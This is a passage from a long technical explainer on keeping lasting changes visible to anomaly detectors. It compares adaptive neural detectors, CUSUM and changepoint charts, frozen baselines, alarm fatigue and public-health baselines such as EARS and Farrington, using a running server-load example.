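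$S_{\text{loc}}$ is the error from the short view, $S_{\text{ctx}}$ is the error from the long view, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that a small network sets for each window. If the short view's error is 9, the long view's error is 2, and γ is 0.8, the score drops from 9 to 3.4. If the long view's error is 11 instead, the score stays at 9, because the long view can only lower the score.

Whether MORA would accept the server's new load depends on its training data. If the data include earlier releases, the long view may reconstruct the jump and the hours at 60% well, which lowers the score. A stuck process with the same readings would get the same reduction. If the training data contain nothing similar, both errors probably stay high and MORA flags both the new load and the stuck process. Mou and colleagues found that MORA lowered scores for both normal and anomalous windows, because the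 weight was not trained to distinguish them.

### How well these methods perform

All three methods improve on older ones on benchmarks. Kim, Mok and colleagues tested CANDI on SWaT and on five machines from the Server Machine Dataset (SMD), chosen because their normal behaviour had shifted markedly. On the machine where the unadapted network did worst, AUROC was 0.45 without adaptation, 0.64 with M2N2 and 0.72 with CANDI. On SWaT, M2N2 and CANDI both scored 0.89. Across 200 multi-measurement series from TSB-AD, the large cleaned-up benchmark, CANDI scored 0.75 and M2N2 0.74, though the gap was wider on metrics that depend more on precision.

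Park and colleagues compared AnDri with CANDI. On four collections with one measurement per series, AnDri's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 and CANDI's from 0.59 to 0.73. CANDI was designed for series with many measurements at once, and on the two collections of that kind, CANDI did as well as AnDri or slightly better. During shifts from one normal pattern to another, AnDri detected about as many anomalies as SAND, an earlier detector that groups similar stretches of data. Park and colleagues reported that AnDri's false alarm rate was 76% lower than SAND's on average.

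Mou and colleagues tested MORA against 23 other methods on data from servers, a computing cluster, a satellite and software applications. MORA ranked first on two of the four datasets and second on the other two. The long view accounted for only part of this performance. Removing it lowered the F-score on the server data (SMD) from 70.0% to 67.2% and hardly changed the score on the computing cluster.

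These results provide little evidence about how detectors handle lasting faults. None of the tests pairs a harmless lasting change with a fault that produces similar readings. The F-score in MORA's main comparison counts each labelled anomaly once, so a detector can get full credit for a long fault even if it later stops flagging it. For AnDri's traffic data, Park and colleagues calculated the anomaly and drift labels from deviations in the traffic itself, and the rainfall labels come from seasonal averages over 10 to 30 years. Both sets of labels are therefore statistical, and a detector can match them without anyone knowing what caused a change.

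AnDri can also wait for later data before classifying a stretch. This reduces false alarms at the start of a new pattern, since later stretches may show that the pattern is continuing. Waiting helps separate lasting changes from brief ones, but it also makes AnDri less likely to flag a fault that lasts.

### Learning with the answers supplied

All of these methods assume that a detector will improve if it learns from the right readings. Mao and colleagues tested that assumption by using benchmark labels to choose the readings. Such labels are not available in real use, but they let the experiment test the assumption without also testing a method for selecting readings.

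They trained autoencoders on nine families of benchmark data and ran each in three ways:

- A frozen version never changed after training.
- A practical version learned from readings that scored below a fixed limit, the level that 95% of readings in a separate stretch of training data had stayed under.
- A label-guided version learned only from readings that the benchmark labels as normal, including those that the practical version would have rejected.

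The two adaptive versions were otherwise identical. Each processed windows of 12 readings in order and scored each window before learning from it, so the update could not improve that window's score. Mao and colleagues repeated the comparison with four settings of the learning procedure and five random starting points, which gave 9 × 4 × 5 = 180 comparisons. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all alarm thresholds, and counted a gain over the frozen version as clear if it exceeded half a percentage point.

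| Outcome | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both adaptive versions clearly better than the frozen one | 27 |
| Only the label-guided version clearly better | 63 |
| Only the practical version clearly better | 0 |
| Neither clearly better | 90 |

The labels more than tripled the number of clear gains, so choosing the right readings matters a lot. But even with the labels, half the comparisons showed no clear gain, and the results varied widely between collections. This table gives the change in percentage points from the frozen version to the label-guided one. MSL and SMAP are collections of spacecraft data.

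| Collection | Source of the data | Mean change | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECCO | Water treatment | +44.7 | +12.3 to +58.4 |
| PUMP | Water treatment | +32.8 | +25.0 to +41.3 |
| PSM | Servers | +12.4 | −2.3 to +24.7 |
| SWaT | Water treatment | +12.2 | +7.2 to +15.0 |
| SMD | Servers | +2.1 | 0.0 to +6.1 |
| MSL | Spacecraft | 0.0 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| SMAP | Spacecraft | 0.0 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
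| Genesis | Machinery | −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.0 |
| Daphnet | Body sensors on people with Parkinson's disease | −8.8 | −21.7 to 0.0 |

The overall proportions are uncertain because there are only nine collections. Mao and colleagues estimate that the share of comparisons in which neither version gains could be anywhere from 19% to 81% in other data of this type. The finding that both outcomes occur is more secure because it held for two other kinds of network and for detectors updated less often.

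In a smaller experiment, Mao and colleagues built a version of CANDI and ran it on 45 comparisons. It clearly improved in 7 when it chose its own readings, in 8 when they removed every window containing a labelled anomaly from that choice, and in 25 when they let it learn from every fully normal window instead. This suggests that learning from anomalies by mistake did little harm, and that practical selection did more harm by leaving out normal data the detector needed. The same failure keeps the server flagged forever under a strict filter.

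Another check supports the same conclusion. Mao and colleagues deliberately relabelled a tenth of the anomalous readings as normal and let the label-guided version learn from them. The category of result stayed the same in 40 of 45 comparisons. This does not show that a detector can safely learn from faults, because a few mislabelled readings among thousands of normal ones are a mild contamination, whereas during a lasting fault every new reading eventually comes from the faulty state.

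### Why better reconstruction can mean worse detection

In all 180 comparisons, the label-guided version's updates reduced the reconstruction error on the normal readings it was learning from, as intended. But in 75 of them its detection was worse than the frozen version's, in many cases only slightly.

Detection depends on how normal and anomalous readings rank against each other by reconstruction error. Suppose a normal reading has an error of 5 and an anomalous one an error of 6, so the anomaly ranks higher. An update reduces the normal reading's error to 3, as intended, but also reduces the anomaly's error to 2. The network now reconstructs normal data better, but it ranks the normal reading as more anomalous than the anomaly. Nothing in the update prevents this, because it never uses the anomalous reading.

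On the server, an autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct loads of both 40% and 60% may also reconstruct a load of 50% accurately. Even if every reading it learned from was harmless, it might now miss a fault that takes the load to 50%, which it would have flagged before the update.

Mao and colleagues looked for this effect in the readings that are hardest to rank, the normal ones with high scores and the anomalous ones with low scores. In PUMP, where detection improved greatly, the updates lowered the scores of the difficult normal readings much more than those of the difficult anomalies. In Daphnet, the difficult anomalies' scores also fell substantially, and detection got worse. Across all 180 comparisons, detection tended to improve where more of the difficult pairs ended up in the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.75. Within a single collection the correlation was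 only about 0.1, so the measure mainly helps explain why some collections benefit from adaptation and others don't, and isn't a reliable way to choose the best settings for a given collection.

How a detector updates can thus matter as much as what it learns from. CANDI normally leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts only small modules added at its input and output. When Kim, Mok and colleagues used CANDI's selected readings to update the whole network instead, the F-score on SWaT was 0.22, compared with 0.62 normally.

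Mao and colleagues studied only detectors that reconstruct their input, and they caution that the results may not apply to detectors that forecast it. A detector could also do better than the label-guided version, since the labels are imperfect and the learning procedure was not tuned to them. Even so, the experiment separates the problem of deciding what to accept from that of keeping the detector able to find faults. Someone who knows for certain that the new load is harmless still has to check that the updated detector can find faults, for example by replaying recordings of past faults through it before putting it into service.

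### Information from outside the stream

When the readings cannot show what caused a change, the deciding evidence has to come from another source. For the server, the easiest one to use is the record of software releases. Suppose the company makes two releases a week, and the load jumps within five minutes of one of them. If faults began at random times, only about one in a thousand would begin in the ten minutes a week that follow a release. A rise caused by a release would nearly always begin then. The timing therefore multiplies the odds that the release caused the rise by about 1,000, while months of readings at 60% do not change them.

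If a release record matches the start of a rise in load, the release probably caused the rise. The rise could still be harmful, because releases are also a common source of faults. The record is more useful if the developers wrote down in advance what load they expected. A reading of 60% is consistent with a prediction of 55% to 65%, but if they predicted no change, it is a reason to investigate even though the timing fits.

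An engineer can test the cause directly by listing the processes on the server and seeing which one is using the extra 20 points. If that isn't clear, the engineer can reinstall the old release and watch the load. A return to 40% would suggest that the new release caused the increase, while no change would suggest another cause. This experiment can separate causes that passive monitoring never could, because it makes them produce different readings. But stopping a large industrial machine to look inside may cost more than a false alarm, so the engineer may have to wait for planned maintenance.

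An inspector can give the result to the detector as a label, and one label can cover a whole lasting change, so nobody has to classify 1,440 readings a day. The label depends on what people want from the system as well as on what caused the change. Engineers define a fault as an unpermitted deviation, so two companies could find the same process using the same 20 points and reasonably label it differently if one had asked for the extra work and the other was running it by mistake. A label can also go out of date. If somebody approves the load of 60% and a process later gets stuck just as part of the legitimate work stops, the load may stay at 60% even though the approval no longer applies.

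An operator can apply a physical limit without knowing what caused a change. If a bearing is rated for 90°C and runs at 95°C, there is a problem, even if it has run that hot for long enough to look normal. The limit can therefore be used to overrule a detector that has accepted a change. But staying within the limit doesn't show that a change is safe to accept, because many faults begin well inside the permitted range. A bearing that has always run at 60°C and now runs at 75°C is within its rating but may be starting to fail.

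## How can a lasting change be kept in view?

Finding the cause of a change can take days or weeks, and an adaptive detector may stop flagging the change long before anyone knows the cause. With the exponential average at λ = 0.01, the alarms about the server's new load end after two hours. Several methods can keep such a change visible until someone deals with it. Each stores information that the exponential average discards, and each has drawbacks.

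### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting factory output, adds up how far the readings exceed a fixed reference level $k$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Engineers usually set $k$ halfway between the normal average and the average after the smallest shift they want to catch. To catch a rise of 2 points from the server's normal 40%, they would set it at 41%. Each normal reading then lowers the sum by 1, though never below zero, so the sum stays small while the load is normal. After the release, every reading at 60% adds 19. With an alarm threshold of 10 points, the first such reading raises the alarm. A day later the sum is 27,360, and it keeps growing for as long as the load stays high. A second sum with the signs reversed can detect falls.

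The chart stores only one number besides its settings, yet it detects changes that single readings barely show. If the load rises to 42%, a three-sigma test on each reading raises an alarm about once every 44 minutes, while the cumulative sum gains about a point a minute and crosses its threshold in about ten minutes. The chart also detects the slow rise of 0.01 points a minute that an exponential average follows all the way to 100%. The sum crosses the threshold within about two and a half hours, when the load is still below 42%.

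If the readings are independent, a threshold of 10 points gives about 1.5 false alarms a day. Doubling the threshold to 20 reduces false alarms to one about every 98 days, but the chart then takes about 20 minutes instead of 10 to detect the rise to 42%.

In a factory, the staff can stop production after an alarm, repair the machine and restart the sum at zero. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, wanted to monitor the performance of hospitals, which are unlikely to close because a chart has raised an alarm. They therefore let the sum continue and treat the hospital as out of control until the sum drops back below the threshold. They also cap the sum. Their example has 100 readings, with a shift that lasts from the 20th to the 60th:

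| Chart | When it signals |
|---|---|
| Restarts at zero after each alarm | At readings 33, 37, 49 and 56 |
| Continues without a cap | From 33 to 86 |
| Continues with a cap at twice the threshold | From 33 to 66 |

The restarting chart does not show when the shift ended, and the uncapped chart signals for 26 readings too long. On the server, an uncapped sum would reach about 191,500 after a week at 60%. Readings of 40% would then reduce it by one point a minute, so the alarm would continue for about 133 days after a repair. With a cap of 20 points, the alarm would stop after about ten minutes.

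The fixed reference level is also the chart's weak point. If a healthy server's true average is 41.5% but someone has set $k$ at 41%, the sum grows by half a point a minute. The chart then raises an alarm within about 20 minutes and almost never clears it.

### When the reference moves with the data

A self-starting CUSUM replaces the known reference level with running estimates. It standardises each new reading against all earlier ones, adjusts the result for the uncertainty in the estimates, adds it to the cumulative sum, and then updates the estimates. This makes the chart useful for a process with little history, but readings taken after a lasting change also enter the estimates and shift the reference towards the new level.

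In the university course *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) calls this "shift absorption" and says that every self-starting chart is subject to it. If the chart doesn't raise an alarm quickly, readings from the changed process enter its estimates and the sum falls back, even though the process is still out of control.

Suppose the server has run for 100 minutes when its load rises from 40% to 42%. With the same settings as before, a self-starting sum grows for about 80 minutes and peaks near 29 points. By then the estimated mean and spread have increased so much that further readings at 42% lower the sum. About three hours after the rise, the sum is back under the threshold of 10, whereas a sum with a fixed reference would be near 180 and still growing. If the server had run for only ten minutes before the rise, the self-starting sum would peak at about 3 points, so only a chance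 run of high readings could raise the alarm.

*A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts* (Bourazas, 2024) measured this effect in simulations. The simulations set each chart to give one false alarm in 370 readings on average, then shifted the mean by half a standard deviation after varying amounts of normal data. The table gives the average delay, in readings, for two reference values, which are in standard deviations.

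| Normal readings before the shift | Reference value 0.25 | Reference value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 289 | 332 |
| 50 | 91 | 183 |
| 90 | 51 | 118 |

If the shift comes after only ten normal readings, the chart takes almost as long to detect it as it would to raise a false alarm. A higher reference value lets the chart detect large shifts faster, but the estimates then absorb more of the small ones. The chart needs much less history to detect shifts of one standard deviation or more.

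Prior information slows absorption. In a Bayesian version of the chart, the user enters an expected mean and gives it the weight of a chosen number of imaginary readings. In Bourazas's simulations, a correct prior with the weight of four readings cut one of the longest average delays from 310 readings to 266. A heavier prior brings the chart closer to having a frozen baseline. On the server, if a prior of 40% had the weight of a month of readings, a day at 60% would raise the estimate by only about 0.6 points, though a month at 60% would still raise it by 10.

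The choice of data for restarting a detector after an alarm also matters. Lombard and Hawkins defend taking fresh starting readings at every restart, because reusing the old ones makes the false alarm rate depend on chance features of those readings. But they assume the process is in control. Bourazas recommends investigating first and, after a repair, restarting with the earlier normal data. This is safer on the server because it keeps an unexplained load out of the reference.

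### Testing every possible split

Hawkins, Qiu and Kang (2003), in *The Changepoint Model for Statistical Process Control*, distinguish isolated causes, which affect a reading or two and disappear, from sustained causes, which last until someone fixes them. Their model is designed for sustained causes. At each new reading, it splits the whole record of $n$ readings at every possible point $j$ and compares the averages on either side:

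$$T_j = \sqrt{\frac{j(n-j)}{n}}\ \frac{|\bar{x}_{\text{after}}-\bar{x}_{\text{before}}|}{s_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is the standard deviation within the two parts. The model raises an alarm if the largest $T_j$ exceeds a limit. This limit has to be higher than for a single comparison because testing many splits makes a large $T_j$ more likely to occur by chance.

If the server has a day of history before the release, the largest value is about 10 at the first reading of 60%, 31 after ten readings and 268 after a day. It then levels off near 379. A detector with a rolling mean and standard deviation over 100 readings has stopped raising alarms after ten readings. The changepoint model avoids this because at the correct split each part contains only one level, so $s_j$ stays at 2 points.

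Keeping every reading takes increasing amounts of storage and computing. After a year, the server's record has 525,600 readings, and the model has to test nearly as many splits every minute. Keeping only the latest 10,000 readings makes this manageable, but the old load then leaves the record after a week and the alarms end. The alarms still last for almost the entire window, compared with about a tenth of it for the rolling mean and standard deviation.

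The model detects a change somewhere in the record, which does not mean that the load is abnormal now. If an engineer repairs a fault after a day at 60% and the load stays at 40% for the next ten days, the largest $T_j$ is still above 100. The staff therefore have to decide when to begin a new record. If they begin it just after the jump to 60%, they accept the new load as normal.

The changepoint model needs no reference level, so it suits streams whose normal level is uncertain. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) compares it with a CUSUM on yes-or-no data, such as whether each request to a server fails. The CUSUM is the best possible detector, in one standard sense, when its designer knows the exact rates before and after the change. After testing a CUSUM designed with both rates 0.1 too high, the paper favours the changepoint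 model where the normal rate is uncertain.

The best split also gives an estimate of when the change began, which helps staff remove a fault that the baseline has already absorbed. Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, simulated charts that keep re-estimating their limits. In their most contaminated case, the process often shifted by three standard deviations and stayed there until the chart raised an alarm. A chart based on an exponential average later gave one false alarm in about 342 samples if the operator identified the cause and removed all data back to the start of the shift, but one in 23 if the operator removed only the flagged samples. The faulty data left behind had moved the chart's reference towards the faulty level, so normal samples looked unusual. Huberts and colleagues recommend updating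 the limits if people can trace an alarm to its cause and starting point. Otherwise, the safest chart depends on the size of the shift.

### A baseline that nobody changes

A frozen baseline keeps a lasting change visible without any special statistics. Intermediate designs, such as baselines that skip the most recent data or learn only from selected readings, make a detector slower or less likely to accept the change as normal, but it may still do so.

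But a frozen baseline turns every legitimate change into a permanent source of alarms. Suppose each of a company's many servers goes through one such change a year on average, at random times. After three months, 22% of the servers are permanently in alarm, and after a year 63% are. New faults on those servers are hard to see, even for someone who checks every alarm. If a stuck process takes the example server from 60% to 80%, the detector keeps raising an alarm every minute, just as it did before the fault.

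Hospital monitors show the same problem with fixed limits. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, of which 187 per bed per day were audible. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, while the upper alarm limit was 130. The monitor raised 15,296 alarms about the rhythm and 15,433 about the rate, or 211 an hour for six days. The patient did have a fast, irregular heartbeat, but the alarms after the first few gave the nurses almost no new information.

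Most of the other alarms may have been even less useful. Drew and colleagues checked 12,671 alarms for serious rhythm problems and found that 89% were false, though 45% of the alarms they checked came from a single patient. They also describe a patient who died at another hospital in 2010. The patient's monitor had raised several low heart rate alarms before the heart stopped, but no one working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

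Staff report similar effects. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey in São Paulo, 69 of 92 nurses and nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 nurses in China for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*. One nurse had seen colleagues turn off blood pressure monitoring, which meant the machine would not sound an alarm even if the pressure fell to 20.

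Overload appears to delay responses to some alarms much more than others. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* covers 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals over two months. Staff usually confirmed the most urgent alarms within 11 seconds, and every 128 extra alarms an hour added one second. Alarms at the next level of urgency took a median of 132 seconds to confirm, and about five extra alarms an hour added a second. The hourly number of technical alarms rose by about 250 between early morning and the afternoon peak. By these estimates, that would delay the most urgent confirmations by two seconds and the less urgent ones by 52, though part of the delay may come from staff being busier in the afternoon. An alarm about a lasting change that nobody has explained would probably be one of the less urgent ones.

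Industrial plants have the same problem in a more sudden form. According to ProcessOnline's *Alarming discoveries*, two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, or one every 2.4 seconds. Most standing alarms do not arrive in such a flood, but they take up space on the same screens during one.

### Two detectors side by side

A learning detector and a frozen one can each make up for the other's weakness. Users of Numenta's forum suggested running both, and one of them, in a reply to catanit, also described how to update the pair. A supervisor examines whatever the frozen detector flags. Once the supervisor certifies the flagged behaviour as harmless, the detectors swap roles, so that the learned patterns become the new fixed baseline.

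On the server, one detector could use a baseline frozen at 40%, and the other an exponential average with λ = 0.01 and a fixed band. The combination of alarms is more informative than either detector alone:

| Load on the server | Frozen detector | Learning detector | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two hours at 60% | Alarm | Alarm | A new change |
| Still at 60% after that | Alarm | No alarm | A lasting change that nobody has approved |
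| Jump from 60% to 80% | Alarm | Alarm | Another new change |
| Return from 60% to 40% | No alarm | Alarm for two hours | A return to the approved load |

The staff can send only the learning detector's alarms to the engineer on duty and put the frozen detector's alarms on a list for weekly review. This avoids most of the repeated alarms without losing track of the change. If the review finds a fault, they can replace the learning detector's baseline with a copy of the frozen one. They don't need to work out exactly when the fault began, provided nobody has updated the frozen baseline since then.

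Running two simple detectors takes little computing power, but the reviews take time, and by swapping the detectors the supervisor can accept more than they intended. Suppose the release raises the load to 60%, and a week later a stuck process adds another 5 points. The supervisor checks the release, finds it harmless and swaps the detectors. The new frozen baseline is 65%, so it includes the stuck process. If the supervisor approved a specific load instead, such as 60%, the other 5 points would still need an explanation.

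Repeated swaps can also let in changes that nobody has examined. If the load rises by 2 points between one swap and the next, the frozen detector flags only about 2% of readings, which the supervisor could easily dismiss as noise. After ten such swaps, the approved load has risen by 20 points, as much as the release raised it in one minute.

### Alarms that stay open

An alarm can also outlast the evidence that raised it if the monitoring software stores it as a record that only a person can close. A glossary from the Institution of Chemical Engineers defines a standing alarm as one whose condition persists, and a stale alarm as one that has been active for an extended period, such as 24 hours. An operator can also shelve an alarm, which hides it temporarily, for example until a time limit runs out.

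A standing alarm does not keep a lasting change in view if the baseline adapts, because the alarm lasts only while the score is high. On the server that is two hours, too short for the alarm to become stale and appear on a list of stale alarms. The alarm has to stay open regardless of the score.

Some hospital monitors already work this way. Drew and colleagues describe "latching" alarms for the most dangerous heart rhythms, which keep sounding until a clinician silences them. Harmless movement, such as brushing teeth, can set them off. The sound makes sure that someone responds, but the quickest way to stop the noise is to silence the alarm, which a clinician can do without finding out what happened.

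A record can stay open without a repeated sound. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to more than a million computer reminders about recommended care. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, although that test covered only six reminders. These results are associations, and reminders about vaccinations differ from alarms about faults, but the results suggest that repeating an alert reduces acceptance more than the alert's age does. Drew and colleagues similarly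 recommend raising an alarm for atrial fibrillation only when the rhythm starts and when it ends.

While an alarm is open, staff can set temporary limits around the abnormal state. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* gives the example of a patient admitted with atrial fibrillation and a heart rate of 130 to 140. The usual limits of 50 and 130 produce constant alarms but give no signal when treatment works. Limits of 100 and 150 would signal success if the rate fell and failure if it rose. On the server, limits of 54% and 66% would do the same while an engineer looks for the cause. The detector would treat 60% as expected for now, and the open record would still show that nobody had approved that level.

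This arrangement keeps the anomaly score separate from the alarm's status, which shows whether someone has judged the change acceptable. The score can fall with time alone, but the status changes only when a person enters a decision. A month after the release, the server's score would be close to zero, but its status would still be "unexplained". An engineer could then close the record as repaired, or as accepted at 60%, and note the reason.

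Someone has to check each record, and a detector that opens one for every unusual reading creates far too many. At about four chance alarms per server per day, 1,000 servers would produce about 4,000 records a day. Opening a record only when a cumulative sum crosses the higher threshold of 20 points would reduce that to about ten a day. If a release reaches 500 servers on the same night, the software also needs to group the resulting alarms into a single record. Otherwise staff may close the separate records all at once to clear the list, and a closed record would no longer be evidence that anyone had checked it.

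### Comparing today's baseline with earlier ones

An open alarm can keep a change in view only if a detector flagged it. To find changes that no detector flagged, the staff can save a copy of the adaptive baseline every month and regularly compare the latest copy with older ones. A copy can be as small as two numbers or include the usual load for each hour of the week.

Suppose the server's load rises by half a point a week, and the comparison reports any difference of more than 3 points. The exponential average stays within a hundredth of a point of the load, so its alarms don't reflect the rise. Comparing each month with the one before doesn't reveal it either, because the difference is only about 2 points. A comparison with the last approved baseline passes the limit after six weeks, and one with the copy from six months ago shows a rise of 13 points. The choice of earlier copy therefore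 matters more than how often the comparison is made. If the load has a yearly cycle, the copy from the same month last year gives the fairest comparison.

Old copies of the baseline also help when people have approved every change. Five releases might each add 4 points for a good reason, and a different engineer might accept each one. Only a comparison with the baseline from before the first release shows that the server now does 50% more work, which may be more than anyone would have agreed to at once. The comparison can't reveal a fault that was already present when the oldest copy was saved.

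## How do public agencies set a baseline when an abnormal period lasts?

While a company can decide privately what is normal for its servers, health departments, statistical offices and ocean scientists publish their baselines and usually their reasons. They also face abnormal periods that engineers can't fix, such as an outbreak that grows for weeks, a pandemic that disrupts three years of records, or a sea that keeps getting warmer.

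### A gap of two days

The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, looks for outbreaks in counts such as the daily number of emergency patients with a fever. It needs little more than a week of history, so a health department can use it on a new series almost immediately. EARS includes three closely related methods, C1, C2 and C3. The "C" stands for CUSUM, but *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* points out that most of them actually use a moving average and a moving standard deviation. C1 compares today's count $Y(t)$ with the seven days before it:

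$$C_1(t) = \frac{Y(t) - \text{mean of days } t-7 \text{ to } t-1}{\text{standard deviation of the same days}}$$

C2 uses the same formula with days $t-9$ to $t-3$. Its baseline is still seven days long but excludes the two most recent days (*Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*, 2005). Both methods raise an alarm when the score exceeds 3.

The gap keeps the first days of an outbreak out of the baseline. Suppose a hospital sees 8, 10, 12, 9, 11, 10, 10, 9 and 11 patients with a fever on nine ordinary days. An outbreak then begins, and from its second day the count rises by three patients a day.

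| Day | Patients | C1 | C2 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 2.4 | 2.3 | Neither |
| 11 | 16 | 4.0 | 5.5 | Both |
| 12 | 19 | 3.2 | 7.8 | Both |
| 13 | 22 | 2.6 | 8.3 | C2 only |
| 14 | 25 | 2.2 | 5.7 | C2 only |
| 15 | 28 | 2.0 | 4.2 | C2 only |
| 16 | 31 | 1.9 | 3.4 | C2 only |
| 17 | 34 | 1.9 | 2.99 | Neither |

C1 stops detecting the outbreak on day 13, when the hospital has twice its usual number of patients. By then, C1's baseline includes three outbreak days, which have raised the mean to 12.6 and the standard deviation to 3.7, so it would take a count of 24 to trigger an alarm. C2's baseline includes only one outbreak day, so a count of 15 would be enough.

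C2 also loses the outbreak in the end. For a steady, noise-free rise, a baseline of $W$ days with a gap of $g$ days gives a score of

$$\frac{(W+1)/2 + g}{\sqrt{W(W+1)/12}}$$

With $W = 7$, this is 1.85 for C1 and 2.78 for C2, both below the threshold. A gap of three days would give 3.24, so the alarms would continue as long as the rise lasted.

The gap helps more when an outbreak grows by a constant percentage each day. Once outbreak cases far outnumber ordinary ones, C1 stays below 3 unless the outbreak grows by about 40% a day (doubling every two days). At 30% a day, C1 settles at 2.7 and C2 at 5.9.

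If the count instead jumps to a new level and stays there, the growing standard deviation ends the alarms, as it did on the server. C1 raises an alarm for one day and C2 for three, however large the jump.

C3 adds up C2's recent scores, counting only the part of each score above 1:

$$C_3(t) = \sum_{i=t-2}^{t} \max(0,\ C_2(i) - 1)$$

C3 raises an alarm when its value exceeds 2. During the steady rise, it settles at 5.3, so the alarms continue. After a large jump to a new level, it raises alarms for five days.

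Such a short baseline also causes more false alarms. If the counts are independent and follow a bell curve, C1 and C2 each give a false alarm about once every 65 days, compared with once every two years for the same threshold and a known baseline. A department that uses either method to monitor 50 series would get about five false alarms a week. Rare illnesses cause another problem, because a week without cases has a standard deviation of zero, so EARS sets a minimum standard deviation. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* reports that New York City raised this minimum from 0.2 to 1.0. After a week of zeros, a single case scores 5 with the old minimum and 1 with the new one. The city also tried baselines of 14 and 28 days, but they hardly improved the predictions.

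A past outbreak can also hide the next one. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2016), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, ran C1 on Germany's weekly reports of one type of salmonella in 2011. The last four alarms came from a known outbreak caused by sprouts, and just afterwards the alarm limit was so high that C1 would have missed a smaller outbreak. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, found in simulations that a CUSUM of a forecasting model's errors did significantly better than C1, C2 and C3 in every scenario.

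### A gap of half a year

A week of history cannot show whether a rise is normal for the season, so health agencies with longer records compare the current week with earlier years. The best-known method for this in Europe is the Farrington method, which the health authorities for England and Wales have used since the early 1990s. They use it to check more than 3,000 kinds of infectious organism every week.

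For each organism, the method fits a regression model to the counts from the past few years. The model gives an expected count $\hat\mu$ for the current week and a threshold $U$, which an ordinary week should exceed only about once in 200. The method then ranks organisms by an exceedance score:

$$X = \frac{y - \hat\mu}{U - \hat\mu}$$

If the model predicts 20 cases, with a threshold of 35, and laboratories report 41, the score is (41 − 20)/(35 − 20), or 1.4. An organism with a score of at least 1 goes on a list for investigation.

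Past outbreaks would otherwise raise the expected count, so after a first fit, the method gives less weight to weeks whose counts were far above the model's estimate and refits the model. This is a milder version of the selective update rule, since an unusual week still has some influence on the baseline.

In the original version, a week was given less weight if its standardised distance above the estimate was more than 1. On a bell curve, about 16% of ordinary weeks are that high. Reducing their weight lowers both the expected count and the estimated spread, so the threshold is too low. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, concluded that the method raised many false alarms mainly because of this and because it used too few weeks of data. They also tried reducing the weight of weeks that had raised an alarm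 at the time, which worked about equally well.

In the revised version, which Noufaily and colleagues published in full in 2013, a week loses weight only above 2.58, a level that about 0.5% of ordinary weeks exceed. The revised model also uses every week of the year and has a separate term for the season. The original used only a seven-week window around the same date in each earlier year, so its newest baseline count was 49 weeks old. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* (2023) explains that Noufaily and colleagues did not go further back because reporting practices change over the years, which makes old counts less comparable.

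The revised method leaves the latest 26 weeks out of the baseline, because a current outbreak would otherwise raise its own expected count. According to Salmon and colleagues, this keeps the method sensitive when an outbreak has recently begun. If an illness becomes permanently twice as common, none of the new counts will enter the baseline for half a year.

Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, measured the effect of the revision on realistic data. They separated 20 years of real weekly counts into ordinary cases and outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year, and added the two series back together, so they knew where the outbreaks were in the new series. They tested the revised method on 959 diseases in two forms, which calculate the threshold from different probability distributions.

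| | Original | Revised, negative binomial | Revised, quasi-Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a false alarm | 1.63% | 0.76% | 0.87% |
| Outbreaks detected | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Outbreaks of seven weeks or more detected | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Average delay for outbreaks of 11 weeks or more | 1.3 weeks | Over 2.4 weeks | Over 2.4 weeks |

The revision cut false alarms across the 959 diseases from roughly 16 a week to seven or eight. It also missed more short outbreaks and took over a week longer to find the longest ones. Enki and colleagues preferred the revised versions overall, based on a score that rewards accurate outbreak probabilities. They compared complete methods, so the figures don't show how much of the change came from the 26-week gap. As with point adjustment, a long outbreak counted as detected if at least one week was flagged.

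### What deaths to expect after a pandemic

Excess deaths are the difference between the number of deaths and the number a statistical office would expect from past data. The pandemic made the expected number hard to define. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) used to take the average of five recent years, which gave 84,064 excess deaths in 2020. Keeping 2020 in the average would have raised the expected number by about 17,000 a year for the next five years and lowered the excess by the same amount. ONS therefore left out 2020, but it included 2021 in the average for 2022.

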